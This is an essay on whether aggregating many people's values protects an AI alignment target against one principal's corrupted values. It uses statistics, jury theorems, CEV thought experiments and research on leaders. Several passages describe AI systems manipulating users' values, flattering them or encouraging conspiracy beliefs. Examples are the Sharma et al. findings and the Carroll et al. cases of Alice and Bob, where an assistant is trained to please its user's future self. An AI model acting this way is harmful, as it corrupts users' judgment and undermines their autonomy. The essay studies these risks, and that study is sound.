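# Aggregating many people's values as a protection against corrupted individual principals

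## Principals, corrupted values and the proposal to learn from many people

In work on AI safety, value aggregation means combining the values or judgments of many people into one target for an AI system to follow. People favour it partly for fairness and partly as protection against corrupted values. An AI system that faithfully serves one person also serves whatever has gone wrong with that person's values. According to the dilution argument, if the system learns from a very large number of people instead, the corruption of any one person's values has almost no effect on the target. Whether this holds depends on several premises about people, their values and the arithmetic of combining them.

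A principal is a person or group whose wishes or values the builders of an AI system intend it to serve. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a week of meals is its principal for that task. A single controller is one person, or a small group acting as one, who alone determines what an AI system serves. An example is the owner of a haulage firm who writes every instruction for the firm's scheduling system and lets nobody else change them. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's values or judgments into one target or decision. Four flatmates use one if they each write down a temperature and set the thermostat to the average. If they voted between 18 and 21 degrees instead, they would be using a different rule and might well get a different temperature.

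Value corruption is a change in someone's values, through power, manipulation or bad conditions, that the person would reject on informed reflection. For example, a nurse who thinks it shameful to take credit for colleagues' work might become a manager, hear little but flattery for five years, and come to believe he is entitled to the credit. His values have been corrupted if he would be appalled by the change once he understood how it happened. The main difficulty with this definition is establishing whether he would be.

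### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, described two problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their users wanted. The systems might corrupt human values by accident, and rival owners might use them to corrupt one another's values on purpose.

The first problem starts from an analogy with machine learning. A trained model does well on inputs that resemble its training data, but it can fail badly when circumstances change (a distributional shift) or when someone designs an input to fool it (an adversarial example). Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People form their values in a narrow range of familiar situations, and their judgments outside that range may be close to random. In Dai's account, an AI system built to help could push people out of that range by giving them power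 faster than their moral development can keep up, or by offering entertainments that are irresistible to some part of their motivational system. It could also give them wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments that they had asked for. Even a system that merely tries to find out what people like could cause trouble, because searching for the options they rate highest would in effect be searching for the options on which their judgment fails.

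One researcher replied that the analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and often know when they don't understand something well enough. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and he expected these checks to fail under stronger pressure than human manipulators can apply.

Neither side had measurements at the time, but some now exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. In between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, users systematically handed their moral judgments over to the assistant, which the study classed as severe. These cases created an opportunity for users' values to be distorted, but the study detected no conversation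 in the sample where this had actually happened. Its method could detect distortion only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it before the conversation ended. People whose values have shifted often do not notice, so the null result is only weak evidence against Dai's worry.

Dai's second problem arises in a world with many AI systems, some of them out of anyone's control and others serving different owners. Each owner has a reason to use their system to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even where the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence here because developers can test whether manipulation has worked, by checking whether the target has accepted the values in question or begun to act in ways that benefit the manipulator. They can then use ordinary methods to train a system to pass that test. Defence has no comparable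 test, because a protective system would have to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, which also change minds, and it is unclear how to draw that line. A person could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be passing on what somebody else's AI had told them, but this would cut off much of what moral development depends on.

The contest also favors people who take their own values to be simple and settled, because they can tell their AI to block anything that might alter those values. People who are morally uncertain and hope to learn cannot give that order without giving up that hope.

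Dai's argument is more convincing about conduct than about values. It is easy to check whether a person bought the product or signed the petition, but not whether they have adopted a new value. A system trained on conduct alone may therefore change what people do without changing what they value, though that would be enough for many manipulators. Another researcher asked why value corruption deserved special attention when competing AI systems could do harm in so many ways, and preferred to avoid the competition. Dai answered that AI systems might learn to cooperate, but that the terms of any settlement would reflect the balance of power beforehand. In a contest of manipulation, that balance would favour people with simple, fixed values.

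Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes both problems. It also includes the worry that power over, for example, future space colonies might corrupt the people who hold it, or perhaps reveal what they were already like. If power only reveals what people were already like, "corruption" is the wrong word, although the outcome may be just as bad.

In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a critic argued for putting AI into many hands, saying that concentrated power is itself a force against morality and that spreading it leaves individuals some room to do what is right. Dai expected wider distribution to worsen almost every problem on his list. He also doubted that the average person is more concerned about the foundations of ethics than the head of an AI company, or easier to make concerned. Their dispute is about many systems with many owners,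 a situation that invites deliberate manipulation. Aggregation is a different proposal, in which many people jointly set one target.

### How a value system could be wrong about itself

In 2018, a commenter challenged Dai on the idea that values can be corrupted. An image classifier that labels a cat as a lorry is wrong about the cat, but the commenter saw nothing for a value system to be wrong about. If the aim is to follow someone's values, they argued, then those values are the standard. The commenter allowed that values may conflict or change, but considered that a separate issue. They expected to feel indifferent between two utterly alien situations, not to rank them at random, and thought any persuasion would work by changing factual beliefs.

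Dai admitted he had no formal answer. He appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar surroundings, or can support with deep reasons, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

Another reply is that a person can judge a change in one value by their other values, including those about how their values ought to change. This reply doesn't depend on that intuition, or on there being a moral truth for values to miss. The manager in the example above can ask what he thinks of flattery as a way of acquiring convictions, rather than judging his appetite for credit by that same appetite. This is why the definition refers to informed reflection, meaning what the person would think of the change if they knew how it came about and had time to consider it. Informed reflection also covers the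 most ordinary case, in which people miss in the moment what they would see under better conditions. Another commenter raised a dilemma that leaves this case out: either people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values never misfire.

Actual regret is evidence of corruption but cannot be the test for it, because people whose values have been corrupted may not feel it. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent partners and relatives messages drafted by the assistant and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They also found users who adopted conspiracy theories with the assistant's encouragement, most of whom kept believing them.

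Appealing to informed reflection also has difficulties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how the target for an AI system can move from what people choose now to what they would choose with better information, and then to what they would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. But people change by drift, by choice or through a transforming experience, and their informed preferences change with them. It is not obvious which of these informed preferences the system should follow.

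*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples that make this problem hard to dismiss. In one, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to satisfy her future self, so it learns to soothe her worries, which satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and endorsing what the assistant did, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

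In the other example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, then over more than two steps its best course is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. If it uses his initial preferences instead, it leaves him alone, unless he started as a believer, in which case it keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to hold. They compared eight definitions of alignment for such situations and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

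They also observed that the same figures fit a story in which the influence is welcome. For example, a pupil might hate a course of study at first and later treasure it. So approval before and after a change is not enough to show whether the change was corruption, and one also has to know how it happened. If the earlier and the later Alice would both reject the change once they knew this, it can safely be called corruption. If both are well informed and still disagree, the definition does not settle the question, and neither does an observer's distaste for the result. The dilution argument still holds, provided that there are enough clear cases to make protection against them worthwhile.

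### Three ways of learning from many people

Proposals to learn from many people differ in what they try to learn. Preference training uses people's current judgments of an AI system's outputs, organised public input uses their considered views about rules, and extrapolated volition aims to infer what they would want under better conditions.

Preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form, begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers show human evaluators two of its outputs for the same input and ask them to mark the better one. They then fit a second model, the reward model, which scores each output so that differences in score predict the evaluators' choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability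 that an evaluator prefers output y₁ to output y₂ for an input x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under this formula, evaluators are expected to split evenly between outputs with equal scores and to choose an output with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this procedure as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers.

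Preference training uses evaluators' values as they are. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency can't be distinguished from one that has shaped what they want. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in practice. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher approval rate than conversations in general. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The team also used 360 artificial prompts, designed to invite such replies, to test a reward model of the kind used in training. Selecting the reply it scored highest, out of as many as 32, did not change the rate of problematic replies much. This evidence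 suggests that preference training does not strongly push towards corruption but offers little protection against it.

Collecting judgments over a longer period does not by itself solve the problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices shift over repeated rounds of feedback. Their later answers deserve more weight if they are simplifying their reasoning as they settle on a view, but their earlier answers deserve more if they have stopped paying attention to all the information in front of them. Their choices may look much the same in either case.

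In organised public input, people consider which rules an AI system should follow rather than judging single replies. A developer might recruit a cross-section of a country's adults, let them propose and discuss principles, and write those with wide support into a document that guides training. Developers already use written specifications and constitutions to generate training data, so such a document could influence a model's behaviour. An evaluator choosing between two replies may not hear any reasons first, whereas participants can hear reasons before they answer, though their answers still depend on the values they have.

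Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the person they wish to be. An AI system would have to infer it, because nobody can collect it by asking. Dai's own suggestion in 2018 was closer to this than to a poll. He proposed an AI system whose final goal refers to the conclusions that a group of idealised people would reach in a safe, supportive environment. The system would learn from actual people only as a means to that end. He suggested this partly because actual people could all become corrupt in the same direction, a danger that consulting more people does not remove.

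### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose that 1,000 people each place a public policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The policy might be the share of a river's summer flow that farms may take, with 0 for none of it and 100 for all of it. If nothing had corrupted anyone's values, the answers would centre on 50, in the sense that the mean and the median would both be 50. People would still disagree, and some perfectly sound answers would lie at 20 or at 85. Write vᵢ for the answer that person i would give with uncorrupted values, and cᵢ for the distance by which corruption has moved it. An honest answer is then

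xᵢ = vᵢ + cᵢ

with cᵢ = 0 for anyone whose values are intact. Now make one of these people the single controller of an AI system, and suppose that corruption has moved her answer from 50 to 90. The system aims at 90, and all 40 points of the corruption pass into what it does. Someone who saw only the 90 could not tell her from a person who had always sincerely believed in 90, since the scale records the sum and not its parts.

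Preference training and organised public input both use the xᵢ, although discussion may change some of them before they are counted. Extrapolated volition instead aims at what people would value after reflection. This may differ from the vᵢ, because reflection can also change the mind of someone whose values are uncorrupted.

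## Why averaging over many people should cancel individual corruption

The controller in the river example may feel as sure of 90 as she once felt of 50. If so, she will never use a protection that works only for people who know their values have gone wrong. One early argument for consulting everyone tries to avoid this problem by offering a reason that people with terrible values could accept while still holding those values.

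### Advice for a builder with terrible values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI system should initially act on the extrapolated volition of all humankind, wherever people's volitions agree. In his view, the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

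Yudkowsky imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world and calls any other arrangement unfair. Yudkowsky replied that anyone may tell him what a superintelligence should do, but he deletes the adviser's name from the advice before he reads it. Dennis therefore cannot ask for the world to be given to him in particular. Advisers can only recommend a general policy for handling such demands, and the sensible policy is to ignore them.

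Dennis is an easy case because he is merely selfish. People also asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He replied that they would probably fail technically and kill everyone, as well-meaning programmers would. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that they had the skill to make the system do what they intended and enough caution to fear their own mistakes, but kept their other values, including the wish to destroy Israel and the United States.

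1. The programmers want to protect the future of Islam from errors in their own thinking that they cannot see.
2. One of them proposes a test. Suppose an atheist American Jew, just as skilled and cautious, were building the system. What could they tell him that would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam?
3. Someone suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out. A colleague points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to rescue a builder from basic errors he doesn't know he is making.
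4. They may be making such errors too, so they should follow the same advice themselves. This is also their best argument for persuading him, since it is the advice he would want them to follow.
5. Yudkowsky now takes the other builder's place and asks what they would tell him. He expects them to say that he should distrust his present values and work from his extrapolated volition.
6. They would also tell him to include the whole world. They would prefer him to include only Muslims, but they know he would refuse. He would give them the same advice, for the same reason.

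The two sides agree on a procedure but expect different results from it. The programmers think people everywhere would come to accept Islam if they learned and reflected enough, and Yudkowsky does not. At least one side will be disappointed, so it is easiest for them to agree before anyone knows the outcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other write his figure into an AI, but both might agree to give it sound rules of evidence and let it work out the answer. The comparison is a little generous, because the scientists agree on what they are trying to measure and people who disagree about morality may not, as the Arbital page acknowledges.

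Yudkowsky also wrote both sides of the conversation, and real programmers of this kind might offer other general advice, such as giving more weight to the wise. He disliked that suggestion because somebody has to define wisdom, and neither side would trust the other's definition. He added that if even the best people are not good enough, their values need extrapolating too, and there is little reason to leave anyone else out. This is a good reply to the wisdom proposal, but the thought experiment excludes anyone who simply wants power or has no fear of being wrong. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether the remaining builders would find something to fight over.

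The argument therefore gives a cautious builder a reason to count everyone, but it doesn't show that counting everyone produces a good target. Yudkowsky also wasn't proposing a poll of present opinion. The case for expecting a better target from more people is mostly statistical.

### What survives in the average

In the river example, corruption moved person i's answer by cᵢ. That movement has two parts. One is a push c that is the same for everyone, and the other is an individual error eᵢ, which is as likely to raise the average as to lower it. An honest answer is then

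xᵢ = vᵢ + c + eᵢ

The first part represents shared corruption, which pushes many people's values the same way because it has a common cause. The second represents idiosyncratic corruption, which differs from person to person and is unrelated to what has happened to others. (If c is not zero, someone with intact values has eᵢ = −c, because they escaped a push that other people received.) Averaging over n people gives

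x̄ = v̄ + c + ē

where a bar marks an average. In the example v̄ is 50. The shared push c passes into the result in full, because the average of a thousand copies of the same number is that number.

The individual errors, by contrast, shrink in the average if they are independent. Let σ² be their variance, which is the average of their squared distances from zero. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. Its typical size is the square root of this, σ/√n. If σ is 20 points, a single controller's individual error is typically about 20 points. The error in the average is typically about 2 points for 100 people, about 0.6 for 1,000, and 0.02 for a million.

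Now suppose c is 10. With 1,000 people, the average will usually land within about 1.2 points of 60, which is the wrong answer. With a million people, it will land even closer to 60.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general result that the average of many estimates converges on the true value if the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct in expectation. The entry describes the last condition as essential but suspicious. It is especially suspect for corrupted values, because corruption can arise separately in each person and still shift their values in the same direction. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people each have a different flatterer, none of the flatterers know each other, and flattery always makes people want 40 points more water for farms. The average rises by 8 points, and nothing offsets the rise because nobody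 has been flattered into wanting less. In the model those 8 points belong to c, and their common cause is a weakness that the 200 people share.

If one person's answer moves by 40 points, the average of 1,000 people moves by 0.04 points, whatever has happened to the other 999. If all 1,000 answers rise by 40 points, the average rises from 50 to 90, even though each person still contributes only 0.04 points of the error. The dilution argument is therefore correct that no one person's corruption matters much, but averaging protects against corruption only if the other people's errors don't add up.

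Averaging can also reduce errors that an AI system makes about people. Yudkowsky suggested that a system might predict what a population would want much more reliably than what any one member would. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something on reflection, but much less sure whether a given person would. The same condition applies, since a system that misjudges everyone in the same direction will also misjudge the population.

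Yudkowsky also expected harmful wishes to cancel for a reason that doesn't depend on chance. Hostile wishes often have opposite targets. In Belfast, he wrote, Catholics hated Protestants and Protestants hated Catholics, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone. When a system combines such wishes, the hatreds oppose each other and the goodwill adds up. This is plausible when the opposing groups are similarly strong and the system counts the wishes of both. This cancellation doesn't protect a small group that everybody else dislikes, or anyone whose wishes the system doesn't count.

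### Majority votes on yes-or-no questions

Some questions have only two answers, such as whether farms may take any water at all in a drought. Here a majority vote replaces the average, and the central result dates from 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. It assumes that one of the two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For n voters it is

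P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right.

If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, three voters produce a correct majority when all three are right (probability 0.216) or exactly two are (0.432). The total is 64.8%, compared with 60% for one voter alone. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) gives 84.6% for 25 jurors, and with 101 voters the probability is about 98%. The votes are like tosses of a weighted coin. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to settle near 60%, and in a group of 101 it rarely falls below half. Even a very small advantage is enough if the group is large. About 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time also have about a 98% chance of producing a correct majority.

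Suppose corruption gives each person a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question about values wrongly. A single controller gets it wrong 40% of the time, and a majority of 101 independent people gets it wrong about 2% of the time. The wrong votes all go to the same answer, but the correct votes usually outnumber them. Averaging answers on a scale lacks this protection, because only errors in the opposite direction can offset an error.

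The theorem makes sense only if there is a correct answer, and whether there is one for values is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard of correctness can be something people have constructed, rather than a moral fact independent of human beings, as long as it is settled before the vote and does not depend on how the vote is run. For the dilution argument, a natural standard is the answer that most of the population would give if their values were uncorrupted. A majority that is correct by this standard has recovered the population's uncorrupted opinion, which may or may not be a good one.

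Adding less reliable people can also make a group worse. If two people who are each right 60% of the time join someone who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 79% of the time. It would take about forty of the less reliable people, voting without her, to match her accuracy. So if an AI developer knew which person was nearly incorruptible, a small group would not improve on her.

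The case for averaging over many people therefore depends partly on how hard it is to identify such a person. The al-Qaeda programmers and their enemies would choose different people. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a related argument against rule by the most competent. He accepts that some people may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by them.

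Taken literally, Condorcet's theorem also implies that an electorate of millions of voters, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, would almost never make a mistake, which few people would accept. According to the Stanford entry, one might treat such a conclusion as an argument against the theorem's premises. The 98% figure is likewise best understood as what the group would achieve if its members' errors were independent.

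### Fewer reasons to corrupt anyone

The statistical argument is about how much of people's existing corruption reaches the target. Spreading control over many people may also reduce how much corruption occurs.

Suppose a farming company would gain £1 million if the river policy moved from 50 to 90, and that moving one person's answer by 40 points costs £5,000 in gifts and attention. With a single controller, the company spends £5,000 and gains the full £1 million. If the system averages the answers of 1,000 people, each successful bribe moves the policy by only 0.04 points. Assuming the company's gain is proportional to the change, that is worth £1,000, so the company loses £4,000 on every person it corrupts. In general, if the full change is worth G and corrupting one person costs k, corrupting a single controller is profitable when G is greater than k, but corrupting members of a group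 of n is profitable only when G is greater than nk.

This calculation assumes the company must pay for each person separately. A broadcast that reaches all 1,000 may cost little more than one that reaches a single person, in which case the larger group offers little protection.

Dividing power also reduces temptation. People flattered the newly promoted manager because he had something to give. Someone with a thousandth of the say over a river has much less to give, and is less likely to think that ordinary rules apply only to other people. If power corrupts, dividing it reduces each person's error before any averaging. It also reduces the error they share, to the extent that power changes people in similar ways.

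The system's builders need protection from temptation too. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's proposal aims to avoid giving programmers a motive to take over the future and to give outsiders less reason to fight them for control. The page calls counting every living person a Schelling point, meaning an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

A commenter on the page objected that giving every living person equal weight is only one of many arguably fair options. The commenter also thought it a poor way to avoid conflict, because it would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. This objection is strong where control is still concentrated. The incentives help to protect shared control once many people have it, but they give the people who hold power now little reason to let go of it.

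The builders also face temptation again if they can inspect the result. In Arbital's example, a group of ancient Greeks build a system to follow humanity's extrapolated volition and look at its plans before letting it act. They are horrified that the plans include no glorious deaths in battle. Overruling the system would lose the benefit of having consulted humanity, but if they don't look, they may miss a design flaw that kills everybody. One compromise is to let a single person inspect the plans and answer only yes or no. That person could not rewrite the plans, but others would still have a strong incentive to bribe them.

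However, the Stanford entry notes that members of large, anonymous groups may feel less responsible for the outcome and put less effort into judging well. If a person's answer has too little influence to be worth buying, that person may also see little reason to think it through.

### Five premises

For these arguments to protect an AI system's target, five things need to be true.

1. Corruption is independent. What has gone wrong with one person's values is unrelated to what has gone wrong with another's, and the errors have no common direction. If this is false, the shared part stays in the average, and beyond some point extra people barely reduce the error.
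2. Reports are truthful. If people misreport their values to influence the result, the average reflects their tactics. Someone who wants the river policy to be 60 might answer 100 to pull the average up.
3. Participants are genuine, so each answer comes from a different real person. Otherwise one person can regain the influence that averaging was meant to remove. Someone who runs 500 fake accounts alongside 1,000 real people has a third of the total weight.
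4. The procedure is neutral. If the choice of participants, questions or aggregation rule favours somebody, whoever made that choice keeps some of a single controller's power. As Yudkowsky put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."
5. The centre of opinion is sound, meaning that what people would say with uncorrupted values is worth following. If it is not, averaging leads more reliably to a bad target, just as a larger jury does worse when its members are more often wrong than right.

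Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that the fifth premise might fail. He imagined that only 20% of people would care about others after their volitions had been extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. This rule would not harm any of the voters, so only the 20% would oppose it. He thought this was a real possibility under his proposal, but he refused to add a list of rights to prevent it. If he drew up ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to let the programmers switch the system off before its final launch, but not to let them steer it.

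## How corrupted a single controller is likely to be

The worse a single controller would be, the more aggregation can help. Controllers might have worse values than other people because power tends to go to people who already have bad values, or because holding power makes people's values worse. Only the second is value corruption in the strict sense, but an AI system that serves a ruthless person does the same harm however he became ruthless. A developer could avoid the first problem by choosing the controller at random, but this wouldn't stop power from worsening the chosen person's values.

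### Who gets power

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 independent samples to check claims such as newspaper reports that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly less effective as leaders. The link with becoming a leader appeared in men and was largely absent in women. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

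These tendencies, which are too mild for a clinical diagnosis, combine boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy. Of these, only the lack of empathy is plainly a defect of values. If organisations promote bold people, leaders will have higher combined scores even if they have no less empathy than anyone else. Something similar may be true of narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, but that extraversion could explain this.

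Even a weak correlation between a bad trait and the ability to win power can matter at the very top. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 and both follow a bell curve. Someone five standard deviations above average at winning power, about one person in 3.5 million, will on average be half a standard deviation above the population mean on the trait. That is about the 69th percentile, and this person has about a 3% chance of being in the worst 1%. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures are the 84th percentile and 9%. This is only an illustration, because a pattern found among managers may not hold among people competing to rule a country.

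Landay and Harms, summarising their results for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, concluded that organisations fail to screen out people with psychopathic tendencies, at least among men. Yet *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012), which combined 245 samples with 43,907 people, found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism went with worse job performance, so winning promotion evidently takes different skills from doing a job well.

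### What holding power does to people

Psychologists have found it hard to test Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. In a 1972 experiment, David Kipnis had students manage workers in a simulated business. Managers who controlled rewards and punishments tried to influence the workers more often, and thought less of the workers' performance, than managers who could only persuade. About forty years later, *Replications of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* reported that, when asked, none of a group of specialists, including journal editors, knew of a published replication.

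Many later experiments used an easier method, in which participants recall a time when they had power before researchers measure their behavior. Attempts to repeat this kind of work have often failed. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, in which the researchers fixed their plans in advance. In the first two, standard methods did not reliably make people feel more powerful, so the studies could show little about the effects of feeling powerful. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no sign that feeling powerful improves physical skill, although the original study had reported better performance at golf and darts. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, of a study of power and ambivalence.

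Some results are disputed. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* lists a mixed replication of a study comparing power over others with personal power. The replication partly reproduced the effects on stereotyping but not those on people's readiness to act. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers replied that the new data largely supported their findings. Defenders of the recall method have a partial explanation for its failures. In four experiments, its effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour shrank or reversed when participants found it hard to think of an example.

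Field studies linking high social status to unethical conduct have also been hard to replicate. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* repeated two of them and found no link. Status is a poor measure of power anyway, because a rich person may not control anyone.

The economics experiment behind FORRT's *The Lure of Authority* did hold up, with a successful replication listed in the atlas. Participants often kept control of a decision when they would have earned more by handing it over. People seem to value control for its own sake, which is a reason to expect them to cling to it, but the result doesn't show that control makes them cruel.

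The failed replications remove much of the laboratory support for Acton's remark. But they are only weak evidence against it, because spending a few minutes remembering having power is very different from ruling for twenty years among people who are afraid to disagree.

### How much one leader matters

Better evidence on long rule comes from the deaths of national leaders. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Changes of leader often depend on the economy, which makes it hard to separate a leader's effect from the circumstances, but the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy. They therefore compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it.

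Growth would differ between the two periods even if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken calculated a ratio, J, of the variance of the changes they observed to the variance they would expect by chance. If θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, then

θ = s√((J − 1) / (T(1 − ρ)))

where s is the standard deviation of the chance variation in annual growth, T is the number of years compared on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's. With J = 1.312, s = 0.060, T = 5 and ρ = 0, θ comes to about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats alone the figure was 2.1 points, which over ten years compounds to an economy about 23% larger. In democracies they detected no effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained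 the ruler.

Other researchers disagree about whether leaders affect the economy more in autocracies than in democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, repeatedly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served. They found that the real order explained economic outcomes better than the shuffled ones, and more so in autocracies. But Easterly and Pennings, who estimated each leader's contribution separately, found that leaders in non-democracies were no more likely than those in democracies to have a statistically significant effect.

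Jones and Olken also tested Acton's remark. If power gradually corrupts rulers, and corrupt rulers hold back growth, growth should improve most after the death of a long-serving ruler. However, time in office did not predict the change in growth. This is a better test than asking people to recall an episode of power, but growth is a crude measure of a ruler's values. Rulers who expect to stay may also plan further ahead, which could hide some moral decline.

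On average, growth hardly changed after a ruler's death. Each successor was also a national leader, so this doesn't show that rulers are as good as ordinary people. But the effects of individual rulers varied widely. A single controller of an AI system would answer to nobody about the system's target, so the nearest comparison is with the least restrained autocrats. Even if controllers are no worse than other people on average, relying on one risks getting someone much worse than average.

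### A dictator's values after reflection

A ruler's conduct reflects both what he wants and what he has to do to stay in power. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a dictator's wishes may be much better than his conduct suggests. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, although Habryka applies the term to a single person. He imagines that Putin has everything he wants, no longer needs to defend his position, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. This process would remove value corruption by definition if it worked, so the dispute is about whether it would work and what values would remain.

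Habryka claims only that the result would probably be better than an empty future, or than one shaped by the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal or a current language model. He does not claim that all minds come to agree as they grow wiser.

Habryka first argues that a dictator who depends on a few supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would personally prefer. Putin probably takes no pleasure in faking elections, and he would have no reason to do it if his position were secure. Habryka also thinks that the contest for power selects mainly for competence. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would take a correlation of about 0.26 in the bell-curve example above. He thinks that the vast majority of people, including most of those we call bad, would want a world full of flourishing beings, and he points out that Putin has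 friends and almost certainly people he loves.

Several commenters replied that some people enjoy domination itself, and might want a population to terrorise even when they had nothing to gain from it. Another doubted that competence and evil can be separated in a dictator, since Stalin's paranoia helped him prevent coups. By contrast, someone in a later discussion argued that a career that requires hurting people need not favour those who enjoy it, just as baseball requires running but people who love running don't therefore become the best players. This is a fair reply to the claim that cruelty helps people win power, but people who enjoy domination may still be keener to seek power.

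Habryka accepted that a ruler who actively enjoyed torture would be a harder case, but he put the chance that Putin does at about 3%. He also thought that a ruler's wish to terrorise people would probably not grow with the resources available, so the ruler might keep a few victims while the rest of the universe flourished. One critic replied that a selfish ruler might not bother to create a flourishing population, so the victims would be a large share of everyone alive.

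Habryka argued that a ruler who hated one man, Bob, could torture him forever without ruining the future for everyone else, and that the suffering would outweigh the good only if the ruler created enormous numbers of new victims. A commenter replied that no amount of pain is enough for someone with a compulsive hatred, so the ruler might keep making copies of Bob. Habryka accepted that such a compulsion might survive reflection, but thought people would be more likely to see it as a malfunction than to endorse it. The commenter answered that the hater would see that giving up his hatred meant less pain for Bob, so he would arrange his reflection to protect the hatred.

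A May 2026 reply to Habryka made the more general point that the order in which someone gains knowledge and power matters. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics and society, he might discover that he had blamed Jews for things that had other causes. If he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything that would weaken it. Some commenters considered making it permanent a blunder that a superintelligent adviser would help him avoid. But an adviser who helps him pursue his present aims has no obvious reason to object, and a religious believer might similarly want protection against losing their faith.

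A ruler might also never reflect on his values. He could use AI to cure his diseases and sharpen his intelligence while ignoring any suggestion that he had been wrong. Habryka found it hard to believe that this could last for centuries. But he agreed that in most futures where Putin gained such power, the outcome would be much less thoughtful than the one he had described, and said his argument did not cover those cases.

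### How much aggregation could gain

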